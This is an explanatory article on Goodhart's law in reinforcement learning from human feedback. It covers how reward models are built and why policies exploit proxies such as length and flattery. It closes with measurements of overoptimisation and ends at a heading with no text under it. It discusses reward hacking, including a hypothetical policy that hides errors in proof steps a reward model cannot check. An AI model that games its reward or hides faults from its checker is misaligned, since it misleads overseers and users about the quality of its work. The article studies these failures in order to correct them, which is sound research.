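# Goodhart's law and learned reward models: why policies exploit proxies, and how causal correction and hardening respond

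## Training a policy on a learned score

The best-known form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from economics, and researchers now use it to describe a problem in training AI systems. Chatbot developers want answers that are true and useful, but no program can measure that directly. So they train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people will judge better. They then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. The chatbot can raise its scores without improving its answers, for instance by writing longer ones. Researchers call this reward hacking.

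### Why developers train on a stand-in

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The rules of an Atari game supply this reward, but for most other tasks nobody can write down the true objective, which is whatever the designers want from an output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to measure success from the robot's sensors, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

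Having a human grade every attempt is too expensive, because systems of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a model to a modest number of human judgements and used it to grade the rest. The judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

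The case for a learned score is much the same with written answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that properties such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Training a model on a score learned from human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it as one of three methods now used in the later training of language models. Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format. RLHF and related methods then train it on style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers tasks where a program can check the result, such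 as mathematics problems and code.

Many developers also replace the human judges with another language model, so the score approximates that model's judgments, including its blind spots. Wang and colleagues point out that program checkers are also flawed, because one that checks only the final answer will reward a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation.

### From comparisons to a score

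The score is learned from a set of comparisons. For each one, a labeller reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute grades in some domains, and comparisons proved equally useful for learning what people preferred.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assigns each answer a number and assumes that the labeller's choice depends on the difference between the two numbers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it for the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. If the two answers score $s_1$ and $s_2$, that probability is

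$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \frac{\exp(s_1)}{\exp(s_1) + \exp(s_2)} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

Here $s_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r(x,y_2)$ are the scores of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the difference between two ratings.

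Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people really made come out as likely as possible. The loss, which training drives down, is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons in the data. If the model puts the preferred answer two points ahead, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the average. If it puts the preferred answer two points behind, the comparison adds about 2.13. Nothing in the loss refers to the reasons for a choice.

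The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the usual way to build one, which is to take a language model fine-tuned on demonstrations, remove the layer that produces the next word, and train the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

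Since only differences enter the formula, one can add any constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt and change no prediction. A score of 3 therefore means nothing alone. To compare several reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each so that the average answer before optimisation scored zero. With the true value $r^*(x,y)$ of an answer on the same scale as its score, Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as

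$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - r(x,y)$$

A proxy is a quantity that tracks the true objective in ordinary data and is used in its place, as the score is here. The gap, which is the true value minus the score, is negative when an answer's score is too high.

Labellers' choices are themselves a proxy, so part of the gap exists before any reward model is trained. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. It also warns against testing a trained model with the labellers who supplied its training data, since good results would show only that the model had fitted their judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model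 that predicted those labellers' choices perfectly would have scored this behaviour highly.

### Optimising the policy

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the system that produces the outputs is the policy. Its state before optimisation is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers could simply train the policy $\pi$ for the highest average score, but the reward model has seen only answers of the kind the reference policy writes, and its accuracy elsewhere is anyone's guess. So they subtract a penalty for moving away:

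$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. InstructGPT's developers applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit overoptimisation, the stage at which the score rises while the true value falls.

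This problem has an exact solution. Write

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. For each prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_r]$. Only the second part depends on the policy, and it is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its score over the penalty strength.

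Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one scores two points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring answer about seven times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.2$, the ratio is about 22,000. Since $r = r^* - \Delta$, the multiplier is the product of $\exp(r^*/\beta)$ and $\exp(-\Delta/\beta)$, so an answer gains as much when the reward model overrates it by two points as when it is actually two points better. Lowering the penalty strengthens both effects.

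In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer, so developers approach the optimum in small steps with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the score. The term containing $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, which let them train the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and the labellers' choices, so it still uses a proxy, now implicit in the policy's own probabilities.

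The simplest form of optimisation changes no model at all. In best-of-n sampling, one draws $n$ answers from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means a harder search. Gao and colleagues give the resulting distance from the reference policy as

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

in units called nats, after the natural logarithm. That comes to about 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. The distance grows slowly because the method never writes anything that the reference policy would not have written by itself. It is still optimisation against the score, and overoptimisation can occur with it as well as with reinforcement learning.

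### Goodhart's law and its four types

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities. The British economist Charles Goodhart had written in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated around the same time and probably earlier, holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

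Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns real regularities, not flukes in the data, and that these regularities depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected. In Steele's example, wedding ring sales might well predict births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Similarly, a reward model's training data may contain a real correlation between some feature and good answers, but that correlation reflects how the reference policy writes, and optimisation changes how the policy writes.

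"Collapse" covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and Gao and colleagues later applied the scheme to reward models.

The regressional type is the mildest, and it affects every imperfect measure. If the score equals true value plus random error, choosing the highest score also favors errors that happen to raise the score. Suppose a hundred answers to one question have true values and errors that are normally distributed with equal variance. If the top answer scores two points above average, its expected true value is only one point above average. Picking it is still the right decision. Gao and colleagues show that under these assumptions the expected true value keeps rising with the score, so this mechanism alone cannot explain a score that rises while the answers get worse.

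In the extremal type of Goodhart's law, optimisation pushes outputs to extremes, where a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the training data, and the reward model's score rises with length without limit. A policy trained on that score will keep lengthening its answers past the point where more words help. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

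Length also illustrates the causal type. Perhaps longer answers are better only because writers with more to say use more words. In that case, informativeness causes both length and quality, and length itself contributes nothing to quality. A reward model that uses length as a feature will predict labellers' judgments well, but a policy can raise its score by padding its answers without adding information. The padding does not have to be extreme, because even the first superfluous sentence raises the score.

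Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart more narrowly than Gao and colleagues do. They require someone to intervene in the system, and they count selection based on a mistaken causal theory as a worse case of regressional or extremal Goodhart. By their definition, reinforcement learning could produce causal Goodhart because it changes how the policy writes, but best-of-n sampling could not because it only picks among answers. The broader definition is more practical for reward models because the fault in the score is the same either way.

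In the adversarial type, another agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of it with Campbell's law and another with the story of colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training on a score resembles the cobra story because the developers attach the reward to the measure. For example, a policy could detect which steps of a proof the reward model can check and put the error in a step it cannot check. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were treating manipulation of the judge as an established class of reward hacking.

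The causal type concerns what the score has learned. A reward model that favors padding has this fault even if no policy ever exploits it, and one can look for the fault by changing only the length of an answer. In the adversarial type, the damage an error does also depends on the policy searching the score, because one policy may easily find an error that was too obscure for another.

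## Why a score trained to predict relies on proxies

A reward model needs only features that correlate with approval to predict it. Some of these features are causal, meaning that changing them while all else stays fixed makes an answer better. The training loss treats them the same as spurious features, which correlate with approval but don't improve the answer.

### Conditioning and intervening

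Conditioning on a feature $X$ means looking only at cases where $X$ already has a certain value. The outcome $Y$ then has the distribution $P(Y \mid X)$. An intervention instead sets $X$ to that value from outside, which gives $Y$ the distribution $P(Y \mid do(X))$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines an intervention as cutting all the usual causal influences on $X$ while leaving the rest of the system intact.

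*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) illustrates the difference with a dog that wants to wear its coat on a walk only if it rains. The dog can see a barometer with a button that sets the reading to high. In the simplest version, high and low pressure are equally likely, the barometer is right 90% of the time, and high pressure brings sun and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The chance of sun is therefore 82% after a genuine high reading, but 50% after the dog presses the button.

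Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on this problem, ten times each, with the pressure hidden. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, pressed the button in every run when the reading was low and then went out without a coat, scoring an average of 2.05 points per walk. A2C, which learns only from its current behaviour, waited for a genuine high reading and scored 4.15. Ashton suspects that DQN failed because its stored experience did not include whether the dog had pressed the button, so it averaged over genuine and forced readings. Giving the dog a record of its past actions might fix the problem.

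The dog got wet when it was wrong. Ashton's algorithms received the true reward, so they had some chance of discovering that the button was useless. A policy trained on a reward model, however, receives only the score. If padding an answer raises the score, the policy cannot learn from further practice that the padding was worthless.

### A worked example with substance and length

Suppose that the substance and length of answers in the training data each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.6 because writers with more to say use more words. An answer's true value equals its substance, and the labellers report that value exactly, which keeps human error out of the example. The reward model receives the exact length, but it receives substance only with added independent noise of variance 1.

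Least squares chooses a weight $a$ for noisy substance and a weight $b$ for length by solving

$$2a + 0.6b = 1, \qquad 0.6a + b = 0.6$$

The coefficients on the left are the variances and covariance of the two inputs, and the numbers on the right are each input's covariance with true value. The solution is $a = 0.64/1.64 \approx 0.39$ and $b = 0.6/1.64 \approx 0.37$. Length gets almost as much weight as substance because it helps predict the true value that the noise obscures.

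This score works as intended on ordinary data, where answers that score 1 have an average true value of exactly 1. Leaving length out would make the predictions worse. The weight on noisy substance would be 0.5, and the correlation with true value would fall from 0.78 to 0.71.

Now let a policy optimise the score. Suppose that one unit of effort buys either 2 units of length or 0.5 units of substance.

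| | Score with length | Score without length |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true value | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Score gained from effort on length | 0.73 | 0 |
| Score gained from effort on substance | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| True value gained by the policy that maximises the score | 0 | 0.5 |

The policy trained on the more accurate score only lengthens its answers, which adds no true value, while the policy trained on the less accurate score improves its answers. Checking the first score's accuracy on the new answers might not reveal the fault either. If the policy lengthens every answer by the same amount, the correlation between score and true value is still 0.78.

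More data would not help, because 0.39 and 0.37 are the weights that an infinite sample would give. Training on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss would rescale both weights but keep their ratio. A less noisy measurement of substance would help. If the noise has variance $v$, the weights are $0.64/(0.64+v)$ for substance and $0.6v/(0.64+v)$ for length. Given the effort each takes in this example, working on substance raises the score more than working on length once $v$ falls below about 0.27.

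The same data also fit a world in which length affects substance, because longer answers give writers room for more of it. Every variance and correlation could be identical, so least squares would produce the same score. But in that world, 2 extra units of length would add 1.2 units of substance, and a policy would be right to write more. The two worlds have the same $P(Y \mid X)$ but different $P(Y \mid do(X))$. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that neither more data nor a larger model can recover the second from the first without some causal knowledge, and counts reward hacking among the consequences.

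### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

In 2022, this failure was known mostly from anecdotes. Tien, He and colleagues studied it systematically with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Each of their three tasks had a predefined true reward, which they used to label pairs of robot movements. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these pairs, then trained one policy on the reward it learned and another on the true reward.

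| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning itself had worked. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 points under that reward, while the much better policy scored 124.

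In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy learned to fold the robot's arm and spin it. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved its performance. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the training movements, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth tracked the absolute distance. The network learned to reward a low signed distance, which rewarded the robot for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not fix this, because distance to the mouth does matter in the task. A reward model can go wrong with a causal feature if it learns the wrong relationship between that feature and the reward.

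One of the experiments closely resembles the substance-and-length example. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs in the feeding task, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The reward model put extra weight on the remaining inputs, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy with the same limited inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, which shows that the missing information was needed to judge the task but not to do it.

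In the itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, a larger network, perfect labels and full information, and still got a policy that could not scratch the itch. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input that directly registered a successful scratch. Test accuracy also did not reliably show which reward model would train a better policy, and some models with 99.5% accuracy trained worse policies than others with 98.5%.

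These were small networks in simulated worlds, but later work supports the diagnosis. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains robot rewards on comparisons with written reasons attached, and reports a correlation of 0.92 between policy success and the reward's accuracy on data unlike the training data. So accuracy can be informative about policy success if the test breaks the correlations that held in training.

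### The predictive-causal gap theorem

Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, claims to prove that prediction favours the wrong features in general. The theorem concerns two quantities that change over time, a "system" that the modeller cares about and an "environment". An encoder compresses them into one number, a weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1. The best encoder is the one whose number is easiest to predict one step ahead. According to the theorem, the best encoder gives the environment the larger weight under some stable dynamics. Using a larger class of models cannot make an encoder that reads only the system optimal again, because adding options cannot raise the minimum error.

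Liu's own example contradicts part of this. Its best encoder gives the system a weight of 0.72 and the environment 0.69, and the formal version of the theorem omits the claim about which is larger. The encoder's prediction error is low, at 0.074, because system and environment nearly cancel in its weighted sum, leaving a number that hardly varies. Its variance is also 0.074, so it predicts almost none of its own variation. The system-only encoder has a larger error, 0.174, but its variance is 2.31, so it predicts about 92% of its variation.

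The word "causal" is also misleading here. In the example, the system's next state depends mostly on the environment's current state, so an encoder that reads the environment is using a real cause.

Liu's experiments are weaker evidence than their scale suggests. Across 2,695 training runs, an average of 49% of the neural encoders' sensitivity was to the system, close to an even split. In a second, nonlinear experiment, 55% of the models trained to predict both quantities tracked the environment more closely than the system, against 24% of those trained to predict the system alone. With a 5% margin required, only 1 of 51 and 0 of 49 did so, and Liu calls this signal weak. Liu puts more trust in a test that changed the environment. Median error then rose 1.82-fold for the models trained to predict both quantities and stayed the same for those trained to predict the system alone. But the change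 included doubling the environment's noise, which by itself would raise the unavoidable error of predicting both quantities about 1.9-fold.

The result does establish that a bigger model cannot fix an objective that has the wrong optimum. But the theorem involves no labels, reward or policy, so it cannot show how often reward models have this problem. The substance-and-length example supports the same conclusion with fewer assumptions.

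### Where the misleading correlations come from

In the worked example, the correlation comes from a common cause, so the score can reward length even if labellers don't care about it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports something similar in trained preference models. On average, a set of surface features correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices but at −0.12 with people's choices on the same kind of test. The features were more common in the preferred answers of the training data, and the models apparently learned to favour them from that data.

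*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which a reward model's predictions would also be right about interventions. The recorded label must be the one the person would give to that pair of answers. No unrecorded factor may influence both which texts people see and what they prefer. Every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing in the data.

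Raw text cannot realistically meet the last condition, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker ones. A limited set of underlying features must fully determine how people value an answer, and every combination of those features must occur. The two conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. The substance-and-length score fails because the model cannot detect one of the features that matter.

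Even when a model can in principle read all the relevant features, strong correlations between them make learning harder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used answers from the UltraFeedback dataset that had been rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preferences from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data, and tested each model both on similar data and on data where the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, accuracy was 69.3% on similar data and 64.5% on negatively correlated data. With a correlation of 0.9, it was 67.6% and 57.8%, so the test on similar data showed little of the problem. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

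Unlimited data would eventually separate the two features in this experiment, because unusual combinations do occur, though rarely, but it would not do so in the substance-and-length example. A developer whose score fails on unusual answers therefore has to find out which of these two situations applies before paying for more labels.

Confounding by people arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Laypeople ask simpler questions and would prefer plain language. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may learn to score medical answers with jargon higher for everyone. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem. An unrecorded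 variable influences both the action and the reward, so the average reward observed after an action differs from the effect of taking it.

To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. Synthetic labels supplied the missing judgements, such as how a helpfulness labeller would judge answers to a prompt designed to elicit harm. When the training data paired each group only with its own prompts, all three model designs scored just under 55% on the other group's prompts, where guessing would give 50%. All three did better when the prompts were mixed. A design that discouraged the model from encoding which group a prompt came from also helped, but it could not make up for a complete lack of overlap between the groups' prompts. The experiment also gave the models each labeller's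 objective, which developers usually do not know.

Selection creates a different error, because some outputs are more likely than others to receive a label. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers training on users' actions, such as copying an answer. People often copy good factual answers but rarely copy conversational replies, even ones they like. Suppose that 70% of users are satisfied in both settings, and that satisfied users copy 60% of factual answers and 5% of conversational replies. The copying rates are then 42% and 3.5%. A model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would rate factual answers as twelve times as likely to please. If developers can estimate how likely each output was to draw feedback, they can reweight the data to compensate.

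Selection can also occur with explicit comparisons. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, the simulated labeller skipped any pair in which both movements were poor. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was at least as high as with a perfect labeller, but the resulting policy was far worse. One plausible reason is that the reward model learned little about distinguishing bad behaviour from worse, and optimisation can lead a policy into bad behaviour.

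### When labellers really do favour the feature

A reward model may rely on a feature that correlates with the labels only through a common cause, confounding or selection. Sometimes, though, the feature does cause the labels, because labellers give better ratings for it even though it adds no true value.

Flattery is the best-studied case. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, who were randomly assigned to an AI that endorsed the user's side of a personal conflict or to one that did not. The conflict was hypothetical in one experiment and the participant's own in the other. In both, participants given the endorsing AI rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% in the hypothetical conflicts and 10% in the real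 ones. Because the assignment was random, a common cause of the flattery and the ratings cannot explain the higher ratings.

A correction that uses only labels will miss cases where labellers approve of something the designers don't want. Suppose developers show labellers counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ only in flattery. The labellers will prefer the flattering version, and the developers will conclude that flattery is a causal feature. Flattery does cause approval, but it doesn't make the answer better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions have the same limit, since they guarantee correct predictions of what people would prefer, but not that those preferences match what the designers want. To find the error, developers need evidence of true value from outside the ratings, such as what users do afterwards.

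Flattery's effect on true value is harder to establish than its effect on ratings. In the hypothetical conflicts, outside readers had already judged the user to be in the wrong, so less willingness to make amends looks like harm, but nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from a measurably sycophantic model improved people's accuracy on average on questions with an objectively correct answer. That result is for the advice as a whole, though, and a policy can add flattery to good advice. The advice also brought people's choices closer together, but less so when the model was made more sycophantic.

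Labellers' taste for agreement also depends on who they are and what developers ask of them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often labellers preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of users, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users voted. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

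Labellers were often right to prefer agreement, because the user was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data may still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Agreement can thus influence a score through a common cause, since a correct claim makes agreement both likely and good, and through labellers' own taste for it.

Even a small bias in the labels can be harmful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models will probably learn errors that push many labels in the same direction, whereas networks can often tolerate a lot of random error. But Tien and colleagues found that random error could also ruin the policy while test accuracy stayed high. Suppose labellers who would otherwise be indifferent between two answers prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its score is then 0.41 points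 higher than the other's. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.2, the optimal policy writes the flattering answer about 7.6 times as often as the other.

### Designing a score that rewards improvement

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem with people in place of the policy. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), the main example is an employer whose software counts job applicants' contributions to open-source projects. An applicant with features $x$ chooses the change $a$ that maximises $f(x+a) - c(a;x)$, where $f$ is the score and $c$ is the cost of the change. The improvement that a score brings about is

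$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people adapt to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where $Y$ is the quality that the employer cares about. If $I(f)$ is positive, the score encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. If contributing to projects makes people better programmers, rewarding contributions can raise $Y$. If good programmers simply contribute more, it cannot.

Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing good scores requires solving a causal inference problem. Suppose a method takes the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, together with the costs of changing each feature, and either returns a score with positive improvement or reports that none exists. This method could be used to find the unknown direction of a direct causal link between two variables, A and B, by treating B as the outcome and setting the costs so that people can change only A. If A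 causes B, some change to A will raise B, so the method must return a score. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the method must report that no such score exists. Running it once for each link would therefore reveal the direction of every link, which observational data cannot do in general.

The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the expected value of the effect. This assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails, for example, if $Y$ equals $X$ multiplied by a random number that averages zero, because changing $X$ then changes the spread of $Y$ but not its mean.

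The theorem applies to a method that works for every choice of outcome and costs, so a developer with a single score might still get it right by luck. Miller and colleagues also say their results are "not hardness results per se", since experiments can settle causal questions that passive data cannot. Developers of reward models are well placed to run such experiments, because editing an answer is far easier than changing a job applicant's history.

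Knowing which features are causal is not enough, because the effort needed to change them also matters. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a score based only on a symptom of quality leads people to improve, because changing the symptom together with its cause takes less effort than faking the symptom alone. Similarly, with the substance-and-length score, the policy would gain more by adding substance if a unit of effort added less than about 0.53 units of length instead of 2. A score can therefore work well with a policy that has difficulty padding but fail with one that pads easily.

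Later work complicates the division into causal and spurious features. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes a learning method that must anticipate how people will change their features and how those changes will alter the outcome. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often change an observable feature only indirectly, through something unobserved, so it can be meaningless to ask whether the feature itself is causal. Length is such a feature, since a policy can add the same number of words to an answer by repeating itself or by including a useful example.

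## Measuring how score and truth diverge under optimisation

A faulty score can improve a policy's answers when the policy optimises it lightly, but make them worse when the policy optimises it heavily. To find where the answers start getting worse, researchers need to know their true quality at every stage of optimisation. They either use a large reward model in place of human labellers or choose tasks where a program can check the answers.

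### How optimisation amplifies a spurious part

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models a faulty score as a weighted average:

$$r = \alpha\, r^* + (1-\alpha)\, u$$

Here $r^*$ is an answer's true quality, $u$ is a spurious part such as padding or flattery, and $\alpha$ is the weight on quality. With penalty strength $\beta$, the optimal policy's multiplier for each answer, $\exp(r/\beta)$, is the product of $\exp(\alpha r^*/\beta)$ and $\exp((1-\alpha)u/\beta)$, so the policy tilts exponentially towards both quality and the spurious part.

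Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write output A, with quality 0.9 and no spurious part, or output B, with quality 0.5 and a spurious part of 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.70. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quality term multiplies the odds of A over B by 11, but the spurious term multiplies the odds of B over A by 55, so B becomes about 5 times as likely as A. B's share rises from 50% to 83%. The mean score rises from 0.62 to 0.67, while mean true quality falls from 0.70 to 0.57.

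Quality falls from the start here because the score ranks the only two outputs wrongly. Most reward models rank ordinary pairs fairly well and fail on rarer outputs. Gans has an example of this kind, also with $\alpha = 0.6$. The reference policy writes a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) with a large spurious part 2% of the time. Their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Gans shows that a policy with a weak enough penalty ends up writing only the bad answer. On the way there, quality first improves:

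| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

One can see why by differentiating the optimal policy's mean true quality with respect to $1/\beta$:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] = \operatorname{Cov}_\pi(r^*, r)$$

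A slightly weaker penalty therefore raises true quality if score and quality are positively correlated on the current policy's outputs, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. In Gans's example, the correlation is 0.88 under the reference policy because the score correctly ranks good answers above mediocre ones. Optimisation then removes the mediocre answers, leaving good and bad ones, and the score ranks the bad above the good. A test on the reference policy's outputs would have made the score look reliable. The relevant correlation is the one on the policy-induced distribution, meaning the outputs that the policy produces once optimisation has started.

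### The founding measurement

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of this rise and fall in language models. In place of human labellers, they used a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, and treated its score as the true value of any answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of these labels for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the policy's scores from both that model and the gold model.

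The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, they found that two curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold score climbs, and $b$ sets how fast the gains wear off. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small distances. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing samples of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with samples of up to 60,000, so its support goes beyond a good fit to the data used to choose it.

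The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero, which is at $d = a/(2b)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the peak is at a distance of 2.5, or 6.25 nats of KL divergence. By the formula for best-of-n's divergence, that is about 1,400 samples. The gold score is 1.25 at the peak, falls slowly to 1.16 at 60,000 samples, and reaches zero only at about 200 billion. With coefficients like these, oversampling mostly wastes computation. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$, so a modest reduction in $b$ can move the peak much further out.

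### What moved the peak

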